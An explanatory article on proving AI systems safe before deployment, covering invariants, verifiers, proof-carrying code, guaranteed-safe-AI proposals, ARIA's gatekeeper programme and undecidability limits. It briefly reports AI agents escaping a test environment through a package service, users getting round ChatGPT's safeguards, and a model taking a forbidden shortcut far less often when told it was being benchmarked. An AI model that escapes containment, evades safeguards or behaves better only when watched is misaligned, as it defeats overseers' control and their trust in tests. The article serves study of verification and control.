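# Provable safety guarantees for AI systems and the feasibility of verification before deployment

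## What would it mean to prove an AI system safe before it is used?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a precisely stated requirement. Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026), in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, trace the idea to articles that Alan Turing and John von Neumann wrote in the late 1940s, and the methods to Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and others a generation later. Programs called provers now do most of the work, because a proof about a sizeable program has too many steps for people to check by hand. Formal verification is usually applied to conventional programs and circuits. Some researchers want to extend it to artificial intelligence and require that nobody use a powerful AI system until a machine has checked a proof that the system meets a stated safety requirement.

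What such a proof consists of is easiest to see on a machine far simpler than any AI system.

### A tank that never overflows

A controller regulates the water level in a tank. The level starts between 0 and 95 units and must never exceed 100. Once a minute, the controller reads the level, then adds 5 units if it is at most 90 and removes 5 otherwise.

That last requirement is the specification, meaning a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The proof also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. For the tank it is short: "add 5" raises the level by exactly 5, "remove 5" lowers it by exactly 5, the reading is accurate, and no water enters or leaves any other way. Controller and world model together fit on one line, with $L$ for the level now and $L'$ for the level a minute later:

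$$L' = \begin{cases} L+5 & \text{if } L \le 90 \\ L-5 & \text{if } L > 90 \end{cases}$$

A day's log of 1,440 safe readings from the tank does not logically guarantee that the level will be safe at minute 1,441. A proof instead uses an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the property is "the level is between 0 and 95", and there are three things to check.

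- At the start, the level is between 0 and 95 by assumption.
- Suppose the level is between 0 and 95 at some minute. If it is at most 90, the controller adds 5 and the new level lies between 5 and 95. If it is above 90, the controller removes 5 and the new level lies between 85 and 90. Either way the property still holds a minute later.
- A level between 0 and 95 is not above 100, so the property excludes overflow.

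The property holds at minute 0, and whenever it holds at one minute it holds at the next, so it holds at every minute. The argument covers any running time, whether a week or a million years, and all of the infinitely many starting levels in the range, including fractions. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes this as the usual form of a safety proof for real software. Each check concerns a single state or a single step, so a prover can carry out the checks on the program's code without tracing any run of the program.

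The method also works when several processes run at once. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, proved that a buffer with room for $b$ messages never overfills while one process puts messages in and another takes them out. His invariant is that the number of messages stays between 0 and $b$, much like the water level. He also had to show that no step by one process makes false a fact that the argument about the other process relies on.

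The arithmetic in the tank proof is trivial, but choosing the property is harder. "The level is never 97" is true of this tank, yet it fails the step check because 102 satisfies the property and one step from 102 leads to 97. The tank never reaches 102, but the check covers every level that satisfies the property, reachable or not. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, calls a property an inductive invariant if it is preserved by every step, even from states that no run visits. To prove a true claim that is not inductive, one looks for a stronger claim that is. Here, "between 0 and 95" is inductive and implies that the level is never 97.

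### What a passed test leaves open

Kang and Kim put the contrast between proof and test in a formula. Let $\mathsf{Viol}(P,x,s)$ mean that program $P$, run on input $x$ for $s$ steps, has broken the specification. Then

$$\mathsf{Safe}(P) := \forall x\, \forall s\, \neg\mathsf{Viol}(P,x,s),$$

which reads: for every input and every number of steps, no violation. A passed test settles one pair of $x$ and $s$. A failed test does much more, since a single violation refutes the whole statement; Huang and colleagues point out that a failed test is itself a proof, namely of incorrectness.

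Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are $2^{54}$ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform practically none of them in its lifetime, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to use the internal structure of the mechanism.

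An exception is when the possible states are few and the list of them is complete, because then checking each one is a proof. A tank that starts empty only reaches twenty levels (0, 5, 10 and so on up to 95), and a person could check them all. Kang and Kim grant that the same holds in principle for any real computer, since its memory is finite. But a memory of $n$ bits has up to $2^n$ states, and with billions of bits no one can list them.

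A failed proof attempt gives an engineer very little information, because the program may be wrong, the specification may be wrong, or the prover may not be strong enough. Huang and colleagues built a tool that turns failed proofs into tests. In one example, the prover reported only that a routine meant to find the largest number in a list might violate its specification. From the prover's internal data, the tool extracted a two-element list, 0 and 1, on which the routine stopped one element too early, and turned that case into a test anyone could run.

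### Verifiers and certificates

A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a system, or an argument about it, meets a specification. The verifier is sound if it never passes a system that violates the specification, and complete if it passes every system that meets the specification.

A verifier that ignores the condition at 90 and records only that each step moves the water by 5 units, up or down, cannot rule out a long run of additions. It therefore rejects the tank controller, even though the controller is safe. This verifier is sound but incomplete. A second verifier starts with an empty tank, runs the controller for ten minutes and passes it if the tank has not overflowed. This verifier is complete because it never rejects a good controller. But it also passes a controller that adds 5 units every minute, even though the tank, at 50 units when the test ends, would overflow in minute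 21. Ordinary testing is similar in that its only mistakes are passing bad systems.

Soundness is easy to achieve on its own. Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* gives the example of a bank that stops all card fraud by blocking every payment. He adds that no analysis can be fully sound and fully complete for any sufficiently interesting property of programs, and that soundness is generally the one to keep, since a missed violation does more damage than a false alarm. He also warns that programmers soon abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms. The preference for soundness is hard to dispute when a verifier decides whether an AI system may be used, because a wrongly admitted system can do what the specification was meant to prevent, whereas a wrong rejection delays the developer and costs money.

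A verifier often examines or produces a certificate, which is a finite piece of evidence, such as a proof, that a program can check mechanically. For the tank, the certificate is the invariant together with the three checks. Checking a certificate does not take great ingenuity, even though finding one may. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is a position paper that builds safety guarantees out of a specification, a world model and a verifier. It notes that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof. People would then have to trust those lines, but would not need to understand the proof or whatever found it.

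### "Never" and "eventually"

The tank specification forbids something. Other requirements demand that something happen, and their proofs look different. Lamport drew the distinction in his 1977 paper, where he called the two kinds of requirement safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, then gave liveness an exact definition and set it beside one for safety. In their account a run of a program is an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$, and $\sigma_i$ is its first $i$ states. A property $P$ is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at some definite point, after which no continuation $\beta$ can repair the damage:

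$$\sigma \not\models P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\, \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \not\models P.$$

A safety property, such as "the tank never overflows", cannot be satisfied once it has been violated. For a liveness property, such as "the level eventually reaches 90", every finite beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies it. The proof that the level reaches 90 uses the shortfall $90-L$, which drops by 5 each minute while the level is below 90 and so cannot stay positive forever. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of runs is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

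The distinction affects how useful a requirement for an AI system is. "After a stop command the system eventually halts" is a liveness property, so no finite log can prove that the system has violated it. If the requirement is instead that the system halts within one second, it is a safety property, and anyone with a stopwatch can detect a violation. However, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as Hillel Wayne remarks in his newsletter Computer Things. For example, a controller that only ever drains the tank meets the overflow specification.

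Writers use "safety" in different senses, which causes some confusion. Dalrymple and colleagues use it to mean the most important requirements on a system's behaviour, whatever their logical form, and most writing on AI follows that broader sense.

### Four things a guarantee can be about

Now suppose a neural network replaces the tank's simple rule. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numerical parameters come from training on data. The claim that the new controller has been proved safe could mean several things.

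The specification could be a claim about the trained network, such as "for every reading above 90, the network's output is 'remove 5'." Such a specification pairs a condition on inputs with a condition on outputs. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, cites a network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, for which researchers proved several properties of this sort. One common technique gives a solver the network's equations together with the negation of the specification. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is none, the specification holds for every input. Another technique, which Aws Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) covers, passes an infinite set of inputs through the network at once and checks that every result is acceptable.

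A proof of safety could cover a single output. Before the pump obeys the command "add 5", a checker confirms that the level is 60 and that 65 is allowed. This works even if the network is opaque, but each new command needs its own check. For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software, the output may be a whole plan. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, define the task as determining whether a finite sequence of actions satisfies a logical formula, for instance that authentication comes before any access to data. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that a consequential action should carry its own certificate, where feasible. The paper states that the certificate would establish only that the encoded condition holds. That condition may not capture what people mean by safe.

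The claim could also be about the software around the model. Suppose an interlock on the inlet blocks every addition when the level is above 90. Then "the level is at most 95" stays true after every step whatever the network commands, and we can prove this without analyzing the network. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists guarantees of this type for AI agents: that an agent can act only within approved systems, that access controls govern what it reads and writes, and that limits on data leaving the system hold. But Kang and Kim stress that every route to the outside has to pass through the guard. If a second pipe into the tank bypassed the interlock, the proof would no longer show that the level stays at or below 95.

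Finally, the claim could be about the whole system's effects on the world, which is what most people would take it to mean. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, whereas a requirement such as "no human comes to harm" relates inputs to outcomes. A proof of such a requirement therefore depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the tank's sensor reads 10 units too low, the original controller keeps adding water until the true level is 105, even though the invariant proof is still valid for a tank with an accurate sensor.

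Success at one of these levels does not carry over to the next. In a study by Dantas and colleagues of agents that handle transactions, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study in a narrow domain, but the mechanism is plausible because a rule about single actions is weaker than a rule about where a series of actions leads.

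### Why before deployment

People want the guarantee before release partly because some harm cannot be undone. Dantas and colleagues give the examples of a wrong medication recommendation and an unauthorised payment. Adversaries are another reason. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got round its safety measures within a day. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. A system may also behave differently under test, though the evidence on this is recent and mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models and found that all of them did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would fear. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference,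 but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the results substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported the more worrying pattern in a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. A gap in either direction makes test results a weaker guide to behaviour in use. A proof that holds for every input has no such gap, provided that its model of the inputs includes the ones the system will meet after release.

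## Who proposes to admit only verified AI systems, and how would it work?

Several groups of researchers propose that people may use an AI system only if a verifier has approved it. Their plans differ in what the verifier examines and who enforces the rule. The rule comes from 1990s work on operating systems.

### Proof-carrying code

The kernel of an operating system can reach all of a computer's memory, so a faulty or malicious program running inside it can corrupt everything else. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for a kernel to safely run code from an untrusted source, called proof-carrying code. The supplier attaches a proof that the code obeys the kernel's rules, and the kernel checks the proof before it runs the code.

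Their worked example is a kernel that keeps a table with one entry per user, containing a tag and a data word. Users may install code that reads their own entry, but the code may change the data word only if the tag is not zero, and it may not access anyone else's entry.

1. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy. It contains the rules in logical form, the axioms that a proof may use, and a procedure that turns any program into a formula stating that the program never breaks the rules.
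2. A user writes a program, for example one that adds 1 to the data word whenever the tag is not zero. The user computes the formula for this program, proves it, and sends program and proof to the kernel.
3. The kernel computes the formula again from the program it has received, and checks that the proof is a proof of that formula. If it is, the kernel runs the program without any further checks.

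The formula has the form

$$\forall s:\ \mathsf{Pre}(s) \Rightarrow \mathsf{VC}(P,s).$$

Here $s$ is a starting state of the machine, $\mathsf{Pre}(s)$ is what the kernel guarantees at the start (such as that the program receives the address of the right entry), and $\mathsf{VC}(P,s)$ collects every condition that the reads and writes of program $P$ must meet. If the user had forgotten to test the tag, $\mathsf{VC}$ would require the data word to be writable in all cases. That does not follow from $\mathsf{Pre}$, so no proof would exist. If someone tampers with the program, its formula usually changes and the old proof no longer fits. If the old proof still fits, the altered program obeys the policy too.

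Necula and Lee tried the scheme on four packet filters, small programs that select which network traffic an application receives. The filters had between 8 and 47 instructions, and checking a proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. After this single check, the filters ran about ten times as fast as filters under the usual method, in which an interpreter checks every step. For one filter, the time saved equaled the time spent checking after 1,200 packets, or roughly a second of traffic. The checker was about five pages of C code. The kernel did not need to trust whoever wrote a filter, but it did depend on the policy, the axioms, the checker and the processor. Together these form the trusted base, the parts that must be correct for a proof to guarantee what it is meant to.

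Writing the proofs was the hard part. Necula and Lee's prover needed a programmer's help whenever it got stuck, and they named automating proofs as one of the most serious obstacles to wide use. Their filters had no loops, which would have required invariants like the one for the water tank. The policy was also modest enough that nobody had to define harm. It only limited which memory a filter could read or write and ensured that the filter would finish.

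### Hardware that runs only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose in *Provably safe systems* to apply the same idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. First, AI would discover useful algorithms and knowledge, as neural networks already do in training. AI would then rewrite these as code with a proof that it meets a specification. Finally, under a global industry standard, powerful hardware would run only code whose proof passes a proof checker. People would stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI, but AI would have no part in writing the proof checker.

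Tegmark and Omohundro would put checks into other machines as well. They discuss a terrorist group that uses AGI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus by drone. Under their plan, the design software would produce only designs with a proof of safety, data centres would not run an uncertified AI, DNA synthesisers would not make the sequence, and the drones would not take off. Any one of these checks could stop the attack. They would begin with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to the processors that run AGI and the factories that make them.

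They expect that the admitted systems will generally not be neural networks, which they call a controversial view. Language models seem to them too messy internally for formal verification. They also think that replacing a network with conventional code after training would sacrifice little performance. Networks are good at learning because training can improve their parameters through many small adjustments, whereas a search through all possible programs can't improve gradually in this way. But a trained network is only one of many ways to compute the same function, and conventional code could be just as fast.

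Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to get that code. An AI could write down what it knows, much as a physicist writes down a law of motion, or another AI could examine the trained network and extract its algorithm. Extracting algorithms is an aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI able to write down all its knowledge may need to be an AGI already, and that some researchers would consider that too late.

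Their claim about performance is the weakest part of the plan. Anyone can turn a network into conventional code by writing out its arithmetic, but the result is as hard to analyse as the network. The plan needs a program that has the same abilities and is much easier to understand, and no such program may exist for tasks like open-ended conversation. As evidence for their claim, Tegmark and Omohundro cite older methods that outperform networks at low-dimensional interpolation, which means estimating values between known data points. That is a far simpler task than the ones people now give to language models.

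Tegmark and Omohundro compare their policy plan with drug approval. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration that the drug meets safety standards. Likewise, a developer would have to show that a potentially harmful AI meets standards that society has agreed on. Tegmark and Omohundro expect this requirement to draw large investments into safety research, as drug regulation has done for clinical trials.

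The comparison with drug approval works less well for evidence and enforcement. Drug regulators weigh results from trials on a sample of patients, which is closer to testing than to proof. They also decide case by case, whereas under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan the hardware would check proofs automatically, and anyone could run a program with a valid proof. The plan requires every maker of powerful hardware to take part. Processors already in use do not check proofs, so governments would also have to replace or restrict them.

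Tegmark and Omohundro think the expense is justified because they believe no other approach can guarantee control of AGI. That belief rests partly on their claim that any system without a safety proof has an exploit.

### Guaranteed safe AI

At the 2023 AI safety summit in Bletchley Park, England, the mathematician and programmer David Dalrymple, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Tegmark found that they were working on similar plans. Together with 13 others, including Omohundro, they wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defines a family of approaches instead of a single design. Unlike Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the definition doesn't restrict how the AI is built, so a neural network can qualify even if nobody understands how it works.

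A guaranteed safe AI system, as they define it, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that developers obtain from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The definition sets three conditions:

- The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.
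- The world model covers all future effects of the system and its surroundings that matter to the specification. Where feasible it errs on the side of caution, by including more possibilities than can really occur.

The guarantee can be a proof that nothing bad ever happens, a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, or even an estimate of that limit that would become exact with unlimited computing time.

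Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if someone built it, without considering how feasible it would be to build.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
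| 2 | AI that generates causal models, which people test against models from science | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Tests generated at random from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
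| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Sampling as at level 6, guided by internal states |
| 8 | – | – | As level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
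| 9 | – | – | Proven upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. At levels 6 and 7, a developer who stops the search after a month cannot tell how much it has missed. Their definition is looser, because it also accepts guarantees that hold only as computation grows without limit. A claim that a system is "guaranteed safe" therefore means little unless it specifies the verifier's level.

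### A self-driving car as an example

Dalrymple and colleagues' fullest example is a self-driving car. Its specification is a rulebook in which some rules take precedence over others. For instance, a rule against hitting pedestrians could outrank a rule against crossing lane markings, so that the car may cross a line to avoid a person. A smaller set of core rules applies in conditions the designers did not plan for.

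The world model is a collection of scenarios. Each describes the road, the weather, the other parts of the car and the surrounding traffic, mostly with probabilities. Experts would write some scenarios, and software would learn others from data. People are difficult to model accurately, so one option is to list things a pedestrian might do, without assigning probabilities, and require the verifier to show that the rules hold for each.

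Dalrymple and colleagues describe a suitable verification method elsewhere in the paper, though they do not assign a particular verifier to the car. The verifier splits the requirement for the whole car into requirements for its parts and proves each separately. One obstacle is the neural network that recognises objects, because nobody has a formal definition of recognising a pedestrian correctly. The rule for the whole car avoids this problem, because "the car does not hit anyone" is stated in terms of positions and speeds. Dalrymple and colleagues point to techniques that automatically work out what each part must deliver to the others for the whole to be safe.

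On the road, monitors check whether the assumptions of the world model still hold. A car in traffic cannot simply switch everything off, so if the monitors detect, say, weather that no scenario includes, a backup controller takes over and follows the core rules. This controller needs its own world model with weaker assumptions, since it operates when the main model has failed.

On the paper's scales, the rulebook would be at about level 3, and so would the world model if experts audited all of it. A proof that limits the probability of a collision would put the verifier at level 9, while test drives would put it at level 2 at best. Dalrymple and colleagues say that after a million miles without a failure, the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is too generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing such a test without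 a failure.

Errors in the world model weaken the guarantee, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for them in a simple case. Suppose a proof covers $n$ steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$. Then the car satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If the car makes ten decisions a second, an hour's drive has 36,000 steps. With an error probability of one in a million per step, the formula gives about 96.5%. This is a worst case, because most modelling errors would not cause a collision, but long periods of operation still require an extremely accurate model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or shut down.

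Dalrymple and colleagues say less about who would enforce admission. Developers would have to supply the guarantee for any system above some threshold of risk or capability, and regulators and the public could challenge the assumptions behind it. Companies or countries that distrust each other could check the same certificate, much as parties to nuclear treaties verify each other's activities. But the proposal has no counterpart to Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a technical solution is not enough if the world does not adopt it.

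Bengio and Russell have their own versions, which Dalrymple and colleagues place in the same family. Bengio's "cautious scientist AI" differs mainly in its world model, which it learns from data. It estimates the probability $P(T \mid D)$ of each theory $T$ given the data $D$, rather than choosing a single theory, so that a verifier can consider what an action would do under any theory that remains plausible.

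Russell's "provably beneficial AI" differs mainly in its specification. A related design treats the AI and a person as partners in a game with a shared goal that only the person knows. The AI has to learn the goal from the person's behaviour and feedback, and the aim is to prove that the person benefits from having the AI. A proof would need a model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, and such a model is hard to obtain.

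### The British gatekeeper programme

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director, Dalrymple, set out the original plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024). The plan centres on a gatekeeper, which usually means a component that blocks an AI system's outputs unless they pass a check. Dalrymple also uses the word for the whole process that leads to a proof and a decision to deploy. For an electricity grid, the process would run as follows.

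1. Grid experts and AI models together write a mathematical model of the grid. A process of collective deliberation weighs risks against benefits and leads to a safety specification with numerical limits. People review every change to the model and the specification, as programmers review changes to code.
2. A training process adapts a powerful AI model into a neural network that can run the grid and is comparatively easy to verify.
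3. Another AI searches for a proof that the network meets the specification.
4. A proof checker, which is itself formally verified, examines the proof. If the proof is valid, the operator may deploy the network on the grid.

The theorem to prove is

$$\forall C \in I:\quad \Pr(\text{unsafe course of events} \mid C) \le p,$$

where $I$ is the set of conditions in which the network might start work and $p$ is the accepted risk. The set can be infinite, which is the advantage over an evaluation with a finite list of questions. The guarantee covers this network on this grid. Any other use would need its own model, specification and proof.

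Dalrymple also gives a sample specification for harm. Slightly simplified, it is

$$\Pr\big(\exists v:\ \mathsf{Harmed}_{\text{AI}}(v) \wedge \neg\,\mathsf{Harmed}_{\text{nothing}}(v)\big) < 10^{-4}.$$

The AI's actions must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. Accidents that would have happened anyway do not count against the AI. An AI that never acts would meet this requirement, so the plan also calls for a specification of success at the task.

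Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each of which was to answer a common objection. Work on "scaffolding" would produce a language and software for world models, specifications and proofs, to answer the objection that nobody can specify real-world safety formally. The machine-learning area would train a controller with a proven limit on its risk and show in simulation that it performed better than controllers without such a limit, to answer the objection that such systems could never compete economically. The applications area would put one into real operation, to answer doubts that anyone would use them. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams across the UK would work on applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

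Dalrymple also had a political goal for the programme, a worldwide scientific consensus that people should use frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. He modelled the choice as a game in which competing powers can each commit to this slower path or race ahead. Under his assumptions, an agreement could hold if the slower path took less than 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

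### ARIA changes course

In 2025 ARIA invited bids for the main part of the machine-learning work, a grant of £18 million to one organisation. It stopped the competition shortly before the 1 October deadline. Dalrymple gave the reasons in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November. Every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, and he now thought that AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities the programme needed, even without its help. After he told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not reject all the bids, its chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

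Later evidence supports him on one ability the machine-learning area was meant to develop, because AI has become much better at writing proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. But those proofs concern conventional software. The area was also meant to help experts build mathematical models of real-world systems and to train neural networks that are easier to verify. Progress in writing proofs about conventional code does not show that either will happen by default.

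Next, ARIA dropped the second round of funding for applications such as grids and supply chains, though it let existing projects finish. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the applications were meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had proved false. The same problem affects any plan to admit only verified systems, because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems behind it, and the overall danger remains if anyone can use an equally powerful model without one.

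Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In May 2026 she moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and verification, in a new version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She thought a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, and made society's resilience to AI the new priority. The tools are meant to let many AI agents write proofs in parallel while a small team of people reviews the specifications and assumptions. Cybersecurity is the first application. Ammann still hopes to reach physical systems later, including controllers kept safe by a monitor and a backup controller, but the programme ends in late 2027.

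Under the original plan, nobody could deploy an AI system without a valid proof that passed the verifier. Under the new priority, the verifier would mostly check software that AI helps to write, such as the verified firewall for power and water networks that Dalrymple proposed in the 2025 interview. Such a firewall would protect a power station against attacks by any AI, whether or not that AI had been verified. It would not protect against dangers that don't involve breaking into computers, such as an AI that gives harmful advice or manipulates people.

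ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from 20 May, offers £20 million for this work. ARIA plans to give three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build security software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and proving a component. An independent group, which can follow all their work, then spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the teams study the results and choose a harder target. ARIA pays for the attacks because a proof doesn't guarantee security if its specification or its assumptions about the attacker are wrong.

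The call remained open after the first deadline in July, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing gave 31 October 2026 as the next date for proposals. Some research on the original question also continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists an Oxford-led project on the formal certification of AI agents as active.

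## Can one procedure tell whether any given AI system is safe?

A rule that admits only verified systems would be simplest to apply if a verifier could take the code of any system and always correctly classify it as safe or unsafe. A result that Alan Turing proved in 1936 implies that no such verifier can exist for programs in general. Several recent papers about AI overstate this result.

### The halting problem

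A program that counts down from 10 and stops at zero halts, while one that counts up from 1 until it reaches a number below 1 runs forever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that can determine, in finite time, whether any given program halts on any given input.

Suppose someone had such a procedure, $D$. A program is a piece of text, so it can serve as input to another program or even to itself. A programmer could then write a program $G$ that takes the text of a program $x$ and does the following:

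1. Use $D$ to find out whether $x$ halts when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is "halts", loop forever. If the answer is "does not halt", stop.

When $G$ runs on its own text, it loops forever if $D$ outputs "halts" and stops if $D$ outputs "does not halt". $D$ is wrong in both cases, so no procedure can be right about every program.

Half of the halting problem is solvable, because we can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting. But no method can confirm, for every program that never halts, that it never will. If one existed, we could run it alongside the program, and eventually either the program would halt or the method would confirm that it never will. That would solve the whole halting problem, which is impossible.

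### From halting to harm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether the program may run. There is one forbidden action, which he calls opening the safe. Take any machine $M$ and input $w$, and write this program:

1. Simulate $M$ on $w$, without letting the simulation affect anything outside.
2. If the simulation ends, open the safe.

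The program opens the safe exactly when $M$ halts on $w$. A procedure that could tell whether each possible program ever opens the safe would therefore solve the halting problem. Pérez-Acle credits this construction to Alfonseca and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that superintelligence cannot be contained. "Opening the safe" can stand for any action that some program could take, such as copying an AI model to an outside server.

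Such a program can depend on a puzzle that is easy to state. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Consider a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds an exception. This program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. He ran it for a million steps, and it tested every even number up to 2,000,004 without opening the safe. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001. A verifier that classified every program correctly would settle Goldbach's conjecture, along with every other conjecture that a single counterexample would refute.

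### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the difficulty extends far beyond halting. His theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, such as never opening the safe. Two programs that behave identically either both have such a property or both lack it. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of the code's text, such as containing no loop, which a simple scan can check.

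Rice's original theorem covers the results that programs return. But a program can do harm without ever returning a result, as Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They therefore prove a version about the actions that programs perform.

Their proof starts from a silent program, one that never performs any action. Suppose this program has the property, as it does when the property is "never opens the safe". They take some program $q$ that lacks the property and build a new program that silently simulates the machine $M$ on input $w$ and, if the simulation ends, behaves like $q$. If $M$ never halts, the new program stays silent and has the property; if $M$ halts, the new program behaves like $q$ and lacks it. Anyone who could decide the property could therefore solve the halting problem. If the silent program lacks the property, the same argument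 works with a $q$ that has it.

The theorem would apply to "never deceives its user" or "always obeys a stop command" if someone defined these exactly, in terms of a program's actions. It does not apply to "does not open the safe within 1,000 steps", because one can check this by running the program for 1,000 steps.

### What evidence can confirm

Kang and Kim explain the difficulty through the logical form of the claims. Let $R(a,w)$ be a check that a computer can always complete, such as whether input $w$ makes program $a$ misbehave within a stated number of steps. Logicians distinguish two kinds of statement:

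$$\Sigma_1:\ \exists w\, R(a,w) \qquad\qquad \Pi_1:\ \forall w\, R(a,w)$$

A $\Sigma_1$ statement claims that at least one $w$ passes the check, so a single example proves it. A $\Pi_1$ statement claims that every $w$ passes, which no finite number of examples can prove if there are infinitely many $w$ to consider. "This program is unsafe" is $\Sigma_1$, and "this program is safe" is $\Pi_1$. Kang and Kim apply this distinction to the escape from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026. The agents needed only one way out, which they found in the service that supplied software packages, while OpenAI needed to rule out every way out.

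The statement "this program has a safety proof" is also $\Sigma_1$, since finding one proof confirms it. But because the halting problem is undecidable, some safe programs have no such proof.

Pérez-Acle's first theorem extends the comparison to other requirements. He calls a group of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms every program in the group and never confirms one outside it.

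| Requirement | Are the violators confirmable? | Are the compliant programs confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never opens the safe | Yes | No |
| What the program publishes does not depend on a secret | No | No |
| The program eventually answers every request | No | No |

For the requirement about secrets, suppose two runs of a program differ only in the secret. The first run has published the number 0, and the second has published nothing so far. The second run may still publish 0, or it may stay silent forever and so reveal the secret. Both remain possible for as long as it is silent. The requirement about answers is a liveness property, so no finite log can prove a violation. Nor can a finite log prove that the requirement holds, because the next request may go unanswered however many were answered before it.

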